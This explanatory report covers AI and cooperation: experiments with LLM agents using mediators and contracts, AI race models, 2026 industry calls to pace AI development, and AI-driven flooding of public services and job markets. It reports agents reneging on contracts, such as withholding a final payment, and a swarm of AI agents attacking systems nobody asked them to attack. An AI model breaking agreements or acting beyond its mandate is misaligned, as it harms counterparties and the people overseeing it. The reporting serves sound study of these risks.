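The hardware is practical but not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which secure processing slowed AI models on one generation of Nvidia chips by at most 7%. They also list attacks that have extracted secrets from such chips, for example by measuring how long calculations take.

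Confidentiality doesn't give anyone a reason to tell the truth. Even with a confidential mediator, a seller can get a better price by overstating the minimum they would accept, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies. Confidential AI is therefore most useful when it can inspect the evidence itself, such as a formula or a company's accounts, which it can't do with a seller's minimum price.

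### How AI agents used these methods

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents could use mediators, contracts and two older methods. They chose six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

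The agents played four games.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given above.
- In a public goods game, each of three players could keep 1 or contribute it, and every contribution paid 0.5 to all three.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differed, both received the lower one, but the player who had named it got $2 extra and the other lost $2. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other, and selfish players end up at $2.
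- In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest while the other chose whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gave them 10 each. If the second player kept the returns, that player got 20 and the investor got nothing.

Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's record. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

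In the results below, 0 is what the agents would earn if they all defected and 1 is what they would earn if they all cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Method | Average score | Score after the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
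| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |

Without a method for sustaining cooperation, the newer models defected almost every time. Contracts recovered most of the gains lost to defection. All of these methods can sustain full cooperation in theory, so the differences in results reflect how well the agents used them.

One good proposal was often enough, because every agent could vote for it. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the choice that was always best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the simulation, models that often failed to delegate became rarer, which removed the gap between contracts and mediation.

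Reputation did badly partly because the agents failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Giving them more history made the results slightly worse.

The simulation is encouraging because it suggests that cooperation can survive competition under suitable rules. Repeating the games worked nearly as well as the other methods in the end, even without enforcement. But the games were small and had exact payoffs, and the agents could not break a contract or overrule a mediator.

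### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One had only red chips and the other only blue, apart from a few for the neutral start and finish. Reaching the finish earned 20 points, and each leftover chip earned 5.

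The agents could promise to pay for each other's squares. When a payment came due, they failed to make it 32% of the time on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another AI model turned the agreement into computer code, both agents approved it, and the code made the payments automatically. This raised their joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

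Agents could do worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract. The researchers kept a record of the negotiation, and an AI judge decided during the game whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 46% of the time with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with contracts in code. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually too few to reach the goal, so the agents still needed to trade. They often refused because they thought the contract already covered their needs.

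In *Commitment To Cooperation*, the code or the judge carried out the agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studied agreements without either. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in which a customer paid a supplier in instalments over 11 weeks. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. When prices and deliveries were very unpredictable, the agents did worse than a simple bargaining program. They didn't add clauses for what to do if something went wrong unless the researchers suggested it.

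Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether agents would keep a contract by pairing them with a partner programmed to keep its side as long as they did. The agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically because it withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. A selfish player likewise withholds its contribution in the last round of a public goods game. Making the contracts easier to keep had little effect.

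Telling the agents not to break a contract first, or giving them reasons to protect a continuing relationship, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned less, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave those instructions out. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that an economy of AI agents will need real institutions to make them keep their contracts.

### Enforcement outside a game

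These results are a serious problem for anyone who expects clever agents to keep agreements without help. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, though. Cheating in the prisoner's dilemma gains a player 1, so a penalty of 1.5 prevents it if the cheat is certain to pay. If a court collects the penalty only half the time, the cheat expects to lose just 0.75, and the penalty would have to be above 2. Less reliable enforcement requires larger penalties, which work only up to the point where the cheat can't or won't pay.

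Software can enforce some agreements almost completely. It can hold a customer's money from the time they order food and release it when the food arrives. It can also control access to a computer or database. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars could provide evidence after an accident.

A mediator for ten polluting countries would need far more power, because it can't cooperate on a country's behalf unless it controls that country's power stations, which no government is likely to allow. The countries could instead leave deposits with the mediator and lose them if they break their promises. Somebody would still have to measure the emissions and hold the money where no government can seize it.

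### Who controls the mediator

A mediator with its own interests can cheat the people who rely on it. Suppose an auctioneer collects sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 70, the winner should pay 70, but an auctioneer who earns a commission can invent a bid of 99, raising the price to 99. Schlegel and Sun cite work showing that many standard auction designs fail for similar reasons unless some commitment also binds the auctioneer.

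Secure hardware can show which program is running, but not that the program is fair. The parties can easily check a rule such as "cooperate if both have delegated", but it is much harder to check that a large AI model will interpret a vague treaty without favouring whoever trained it. Dafoe and colleagues raise a related worry about rules that AI designs. People may accept elections partly because they can understand how the votes are counted, so they might not trust a better system that nobody understands.

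The AI should probably have as little discretion as possible. It could draft the terms, and a short program that both sides have approved could carry them out, much as in the more successful contracts that Wyse and colleagues tested. This works for payments and deadlines. The parties will still need a judge to decide whether someone has kept a promise to negotiate in good faith, and they will want to be able to choose and dismiss that judge. Ostrom's fishing and farming communities usually insisted on the same control over their monitors.

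### Parties that are doing well already

Someone who gains from the present arrangement has little reason to hand decisions to a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their methods can achieve outcomes that every player prefers to an existing equilibrium, but their theorem doesn't cover changes that would leave a player worse off.

Contracts can sometimes solve this by paying the player who would lose from a change. In one example, a player gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by changing, but the change would bring a second player 10. If the second player promises to pay 5 for the change, both end up with 5. A mediator that only chooses actions could not arrange that payment.

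Even when such a deal exists, AI agents may not find it. On some of Wyse and colleagues' boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and score 70, while the other was stuck at 0 without help. If the stronger agent paid for one of the weaker agent's squares, and took a route on which the weaker agent paid for two of the stronger agent's squares, they would end with 75 and 65. Without a contract, no model found a deal that left both agents better off on any of these boards. Contracts written in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's.

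More capable agents may well find these deals. But when many people benefit from a change, each would still like the others to make the necessary sacrifices. And a powerful party may not want a fair mediator if it expects to get more from unequal bargaining.

### Threats and cartels

Commitments can also make conflict more profitable for one side. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can lock the steering wheel in view of the other therefore gains 0.5 at the other's expense. If both lock their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

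Dafoe and colleagues suggest putting more effort into commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, than into those that one party can make alone, such as the locked wheel, which the other driver would never agree to. This is a sensible way to discourage threats, but it doesn't protect people outside the agreement. Companies that fix prices all consent to the cartel, and their customers pay more as a result. A mediator that helps countries cut pollution could also help companies enforce a cartel.

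Dafoe and colleagues still expect that large improvements in the ability to cooperate, if widely shared, will do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits the people who take part, while improvements in the ability to threaten tend to cancel out if everyone has them. They also point out that larger cooperating groups have historically tended to do better than smaller, more predatory ones. They call their expectation a hypothesis, and it depends largely on the improvements being widely shared. If one government or company has much better AI than the rest, its extra power to threaten will not cancel out.

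## The view that interests and power are the obstacle

Mediators and contracts work best for parties who all want an agreement. Sceptics such as Noah Gordon point out that many bad arrangements survive because somebody powerful benefits from them. Suppose a president's brother owns the country's only port and earns 5,000 a year from its high fees. A second port would save traders 8,000 a year, but the brother would lose his 5,000, so the president refuses to license it.

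The traders could pay the brother 6,000 a year to accept the new port, and everyone would gain. The reasoning behind the Coase theorem implies that somebody should strike this deal. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why such deals often fail. People who hold political power can't make binding promises, because no outside agency is strong enough to enforce them. The president could collect the traders' money for a year and then close the new port. The traders may be no more reliable, since they could stop paying and back a rival for the presidency once the port has made them rich.

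A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this argument. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players had them and even if using them shifted power. But a commitment that an experiment's rules can enforce may not hold for a president, who writes the rules. Software could release the traders' payments month by month, but it can't stop soldiers from closing the port.

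### Who will build the institution?

People who lose from a bad arrangement often fail to organise against it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff on sugar brings five sugar companies 20 million each and costs 10 million households 15 each. The households lose 150 million in total, while the companies gain only 100 million. But if a company can raise the tariff's chance of survival by ten percentage points by spending 1 million on lobbying, it gets back 2 million on average. A household that gives its whole 15 to a campaign against the tariff has almost no effect on whether the tariff survives.

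This second-order free riding affects campaigns, courts and treaty secretariats. AI could make organising much cheaper. If a household's agent could join the campaign for one cent, a selfish household would still have no reason to pay, but many people are not that selfish and could easily give a cent. The companies will have AI lobbyists too, but cheaper organising should help the households more, because the companies were few enough to organise without it.

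### Audits need someone to act on them

Krier responds to worries about power by arguing that transparency and automated audits would make abuse riskier. That depends on whether anyone can punish the abuse an audit finds. Better detection makes a fine a stronger deterrent, but even certain detection won't deter a corrupt official whom nobody can fine.

There is some evidence from Brazil, where the federal government audited randomly chosen municipalities and published the results. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities audited before and after the 2004 elections and found that published evidence of corruption hurt mayors' chances of re-election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. These mayors were subject to elections and did not control the auditors.

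Krier's answer therefore works well for mayors, contractors and minor officials, but much less well for a government that can dismiss the auditors or decide what they may look at. Publicity can still threaten such a government, because people are more willing to protest when they know that their neighbours are angry too. Many governments censor the news for this reason. They can also use the same auditing tools against their critics.

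### Slow institutions

Institutions can cause delays even when nobody is abusing power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by technical progress. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues go further than many sceptics would and ask whether trials could be faster. They criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also value institutions as a source of stability.

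Their essay announces a new research organisation, so it mostly sets out a view rather than testing one. But it distinguishes two problems that tend to be lumped together as "power". A regulator may be slow because a profession wants to keep competitors out, or because nobody has yet worked out a quicker way to check that a drug is safe. AI could help a lot with the second problem, but solving the first requires somebody to defeat the profession or buy it off.

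### The layoff trap

Failures of cooperation sometimes hurt even the powerful. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that lose customers by replacing workers with AI, because workers are also consumers.

Suppose there are seven identical firms. With numbers from one of the paper's charts, scaled so that a worker costs 100, AI does the same job for 30, saving 70. A laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost 100 through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each layoff therefore reduces the seven firms' combined sales by 35, but the firm that made the layoff loses only a seventh of that, or 5.

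The cost of automating a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. A firm automates jobs until that cost reaches 65, which is the saving of 70 minus its own 5 in lost sales, so it automates 65% of its jobs. If the firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35%.

| | Jobs automated | Owners' gain per original job | Workers' income per original job |
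|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the firms together | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| What each firm chooses | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |

Owners and workers would both be better off at 35% automation than at 65%. But 65% is each firm's best choice whatever the other six do (a dominant strategy), so foreseeing the loss doesn't change its decision. Better AI makes matters worse in this model. If AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm automates further to win customers from its rivals, but because they all do this, none gains market share.

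Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with the employer. If the agents win a payment of 20 for each lost job, the gap between what firms choose and what would be best for them as a group shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 21. Most of the lost sales fall on other firms, which aren't part of those negotiations.

The firms could also bargain with one another, but a firm that breaks a seven-way agreement and returns to automating 65% of its jobs raises its gain per job from 6.1 to 10.6. A binding agreement would not be enough if firms could refuse to sign it. If six firms sign and do what is best for the six, they automate 40% of their jobs. The seventh then gains 9.1 per job if it stays out and 6.1 if it joins.

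Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that incentives, not transaction costs, are the obstacle, so even costless negotiation fails. This is true of promises that nobody enforces, but their own formulas show that an agreement binding all seven firms would work. They rule out such an agreement partly by assuming that firms can't observe how much their rivals automate. AI that audits payrolls and software purchases might make this observable. The firms would then have to deal with holdouts, and perhaps with a competition authority that considers the agreement a cartel.

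Their remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales it costs other firms, which is 30 in this example. The firm's saving falls from 70 to 40, or 35 after its own lost sales, so it stops automating at 35%. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because the most profitable choice would still be the most profitable after a fifth of any profit was taken. A universal basic income would support the workers without changing what firms do. Governments can demand the records needed for such a tax on automation, but a country that acts alone may push automation abroad, in which case the remedy would itself depend on cooperation between countries.

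The result depends mainly on the assumption that laid-off workers do not recover their lost income. If they recovered 90% of it, the gap would be only about 4 points. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Past layoffs have caused large and lasting earnings losses, but this doesn't show what will happen across a whole economy. The assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products matters less. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms would still automate 61% of jobs.

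The model also has one industry, one period and no central bank trying to keep total spending up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that its measure of welfare counts money, so it misses some of the benefit when AI makes goods cheaper. They describe the trap as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it has already caused a crisis.

### The race to build AI

The companies that develop AI may have a cooperation problem of their own. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models it as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care.

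In the model, winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's safe win depends on a parameter called enmity. That win is as good as the team's own when enmity is 0 and as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 in skill, both know it, and enmity is 1. The team behind would give up all care to win, so the leader can set its own care no higher than 0.3 if it is to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its care to 0.6. The other team could then win only by setting its care below 0.3, and it does just as well by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

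Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and one another's progress. Suppose each of two teams has a skill equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's skill, both choose care of 0.5 and disaster has a 50% chance. If both skills are public, the leader's care equals its lead. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. A team that knows it is far ahead can take more care, but close races are more common, and in those both teams know that taking less care could decide who wins.

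This result counts against the claim that more monitoring always helps. But the dangerous information in this model is about who is ahead. Information about how careful each team is could reduce the danger, because teams could then agree to be careful as long as their rivals are. The model leaves out such agreements, as well as governments, and it assumes that only the first team to finish matters.

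### What the developers did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

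On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

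Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX were among those who responded favourably. David Sacks, a White House adviser, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

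The companies have two answers. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation the company wants (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel outlining legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the field as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and that the government might be able to block training or releases. On the same day as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits.

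Acting alone, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also adopted its own 14-day wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

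In September, Sacks described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major players, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He later called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than newcomers, and a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

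Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A company looking for protection would probably want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and opposes any weakening of liability. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of a "race to the top", in which it stays near the front and sets an example of safety for others to copy. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the added speed.

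### A dilemma, a stag hunt or a disagreement?

The kind of problem the developers face depends on how dangerous they believe the race is. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to race or slow down. Leaving the danger aside, each gets 10 if both race and 9 if both slow down, because the benefits arrive later. If only one races, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. A catastrophe would reduce each laboratory's result by 100, and can happen only if at least one laboratory races. The table gives one laboratory's average result for three beliefs about the chance of catastrophe.

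| | 0% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Both race | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| It races and the other slows down | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| It slows down and the other races | 4 | 1 | −6 |

If both believe the chance is 3%, they face a social dilemma in which each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slow down. At 10% they face a stag hunt, because each does best to slow down if it expects the other to. At 0% both prefer the race, so racing is not a failure of cooperation. With these payoffs, the dilemma begins at 1% and turns into a stag hunt at 7%.

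Beliefs may also differ. A laboratory that puts the chance at 10% can expect a rival that puts it at zero to race. It then does better to race as well, getting 0 instead of −6. So one confident laboratory can keep all the others racing, including those that are most afraid.

The developers' public statements sound most like a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The speed of the September endorsements also suggests that some leaders had been waiting for others to speak. But companies give up very little by endorsing a slower pace, and in a pure stag hunt those assurances should have done much to bring about a slowdown. The companies were still asking for laws in December. Anthropic's wait of 14 days is shorter than the 60 to 90 it wants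 everyone to observe. The difference shows how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to do the same, which fits either game.

A law with inspections and penalties could help in both games, because it would reassure the fearful and deter anyone tempted to race. It would not settle a disagreement about the danger, but better evidence might. Such evidence could also change companies' incentives. A company that learned that the chance of catastrophe was 10% rather than 3% would no longer gain by racing against a rival that had slowed down.

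### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November, represents the other side of that disagreement. In September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), and he wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He did not think that speed should mean releasing unsafe products, and in August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nvidia sells the chips used in the race, so Huang had an interest in its continuing, but Anthropic has at least as strong an interest in slowing its rivals, and neither interest shows who is right about the risk.

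Delaying AI could lead to many deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more people die. Someone who thinks the delay would lower the chance of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would still accept it, because that would save 8 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. The delay would seem terrible to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is already zero, since it wouldn't save anyone.

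A slowdown could also hand the lead to someone worse. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that once AI starts building AI, speed, security and safety become a single strategy, and that the United States must not lose its edge over China. Amodei shares some of this worry, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Croucher and Amodei disagree about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up. Slowing down would sacrifice some of that lead and leave much of the danger if China would race regardless, but refusing to try would waste the chance of an agreement if China would slow down in return. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but doesn't require either of them to slow down.

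Kapoor and colleagues doubt the emphasis on slowing AI for a different reason. They accept that time can be valuable, but think that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that capability alone decides what happens to society. If trials and regulators set the pace of medicine, delaying AI models by a few months would postpone fewer cures than the earlier calculation suggests. Kapoor and colleagues want more effort to go into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI that people misuse or lose control of. Some of this work helps whether or not any laboratory slows down. For example, a hospital can protect its own patients by securing its computers against AI-assisted attacks.

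## The view that AI makes cooperation harder

Even if the developers stopped racing one another, AI that does exactly what its users ask could make cooperation harder. People have hopes for AI agents largely because the agents can write, search and negotiate with little effort. But text that takes little effort to produce still uses up readers' time, and it makes it harder to tell which writers are serious or skilled. AI may also help sellers keep their prices high without an agreement between them.

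### When everyone can write to the council

Suppose a council officer can read 100 letters a week. In a typical week, 60 residents have a serious problem, and having the officer read about it is worth 10 to each of them. Another 940 have a minor complaint, worth 1. Writing a letter takes most people effort worth 2, so nobody writes about a minor complaint. Of the 60 with serious problems, 40 write. The other 20 struggle so much with formal letters that writing one would take effort worth 15, so they don't write.

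AI then makes writing a letter almost effortless, so all 1,000 residents write. If the officer picks 100 letters at random, about six concern serious problems. The officer's attention has become a common-pool resource, like Hardin's pasture. Each letter takes up time that another resident needed, but a resident who holds back only leaves more time for everyone else. Someone with a minor complaint this week may have a serious problem next month, so most residents are worse off over a year.

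| Arrangement | Letters that reach the officer | Serious problems the officer reads about, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40 |
| AI writes, no limits | 1,000 | 6 |
| AI writes, and each letter costs a fee of 2 | 60 | 60 |
| AI writes, and another AI sorts the letters with 95% accuracy | 104 | 55 |
| AI writes, and another AI sorts the letters with 80% accuracy | 236 | 20 |

The damage occurs when residents write letters with AI but the council still reads them in the old way. With a suitable fee or a very accurate sorter, the council does better than it did before AI, because it now hears from the 20 residents who previously could not manage to write a letter.

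### Floods in 2025 and 2026

Several public services seem to be in that position. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) distinguishes between a flood of more requests and a flood of longer or more complicated ones, and collects 84 possible cases from 11 countries. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists information requests, responses to planning consultations and civil court claims among them. In each case a public body or a credible observer blamed the public's use of AI, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, charts surging demand for twelve government services around the world, but says AI may not be the only reason.

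In Britain, the length of letters seems to be at least as much of a problem as their number. Complaints to councils that once ran to two pages are now often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak. If the 60 serious letters in the example grew from two pages to twenty, the officer would get through ten of them, even if no extra letters arrived. The regulator for information requests says that those written with AI may include repetition, irrelevant comments and invented facts, so that staff struggle to tell what the person wants. Thomas (2026) reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council, in Wales, describes a "wave"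 of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing".

Volunteers have the same difficulty. The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026, after the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen below one in twenty. He later said that the bad reports had been replaced by a growing number of good ones, most of them produced with AI's help. Somebody still has to read the good reports and fix the flaws, so better AI may improve the reports without reducing the workload.

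### Fees, limits and AI readers

A fee makes senders take account of how much of other people's time they use. Shahidi and colleagues expect social media platforms to charge for posts for this reason. They also point to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, which lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit. A council can spend the money it collects in fees, whereas the time people used to spend writing letters was lost. But a fee also keeps out people who can't afford it, which may be acceptable for an advertiser but is much less so for someone appealing against the loss of a disability benefit. A council could refund the fee when a complaint is justified, though a poor resident would still have to find the money first.

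Schmitz and colleagues point out that limiting how many requests each person may send doesn't limit their length. It also doesn't stop more people from writing. Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, already had such limits. Free members could apply for six jobs a month and had to pay to apply for more (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that the average coding job still attracted 63 applications in the twenty months after ChatGPT's release, up from 29 before it. Each worker sent only about 23% more applications, but 46% more workers applied, and there were fewer jobs. AI was probably not the only cause. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but this was a much smaller share of the applications they received.

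A limit on length looks more promising, because AI can shorten a complaint as easily as it can pad one. Some British bodies have set word limits or introduced fixed forms, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of Guardian reporting. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. The government has also introduced two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England, according to Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026).

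These tools could remove much of the congestion, but the table shows that this depends heavily on their accuracy. When grumbles greatly outnumber serious problems, a sorter that is right 80% of the time passes on nearly four grumbles for every serious letter. Accuracy may also fall once people know how the sorter works, since any resident can ask an AI to make a grumble sound urgent.

The best reply to worries about congestion is that some of the extra requests are ones people were always entitled to make. Freedman argues that governments often make their services difficult to use on purpose, which rations demand. If AI helps thousands of people claim a benefit they had missed, officials have more work because the benefit is reaching the right people. Schmitz and colleagues warn that governments will probably respond with fees and other barriers instead of hiring enough staff or improving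 their systems. Those barriers would ration demand again, and people who struggle with official procedures would again be the first to give up.

### When effort no longer shows who is good

AI can also make job applications less informative to employers. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes time or money can reveal something that words alone can't. Suppose a carefully tailored application is worth an extra $10 to the applicant on average. A good programmer sees at once what the job needs and can write one with $4 worth of time, while a weak programmer would need $15 worth. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can learn something about skill from the application even if it contains no proof of it. If AI writes it for free, both programmers send one, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

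Galdin and Silbert tested this with records of about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had an AI model score the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the job description, understood the task and written something specific to it. They marked down any that the worker had largely copied from another application. They estimated how long each worker had spent on an application from clicks on the website.

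Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who spent longer on their applications got higher scores, and among those hired, those who had made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers seem to have noticed, since a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By spring 2024 the same difference was worth only about $15. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well.

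To see how this might affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the information in applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Better programmers tended to charge more, so they lost work once employers could no longer recognise their ability. Employers lost almost nothing, because cheaper labour made up for worse work. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work from good programmers to weak ones.

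The simulation assumes that employers find no new source of information, which makes it a pessimistic case. Cui and colleagues studied what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and an employer's decision to contact the applicant weakened by 52%, starting within the first month. Employers relied more on workers' records instead, and the link between reputation scores and being contacted strengthened by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months. This suggests that employers adapted quickly, but the change may have hurt newcomers, because a talented beginner could once stand out with a thoughtful letter but needs years to build a long record of good reviews.

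### Can AI interviews restore the information?

AI might also give employers better evidence about applicants than a letter does. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those the firm hired were no less productive, so the recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. However, technical faults disrupted about 7% of them, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

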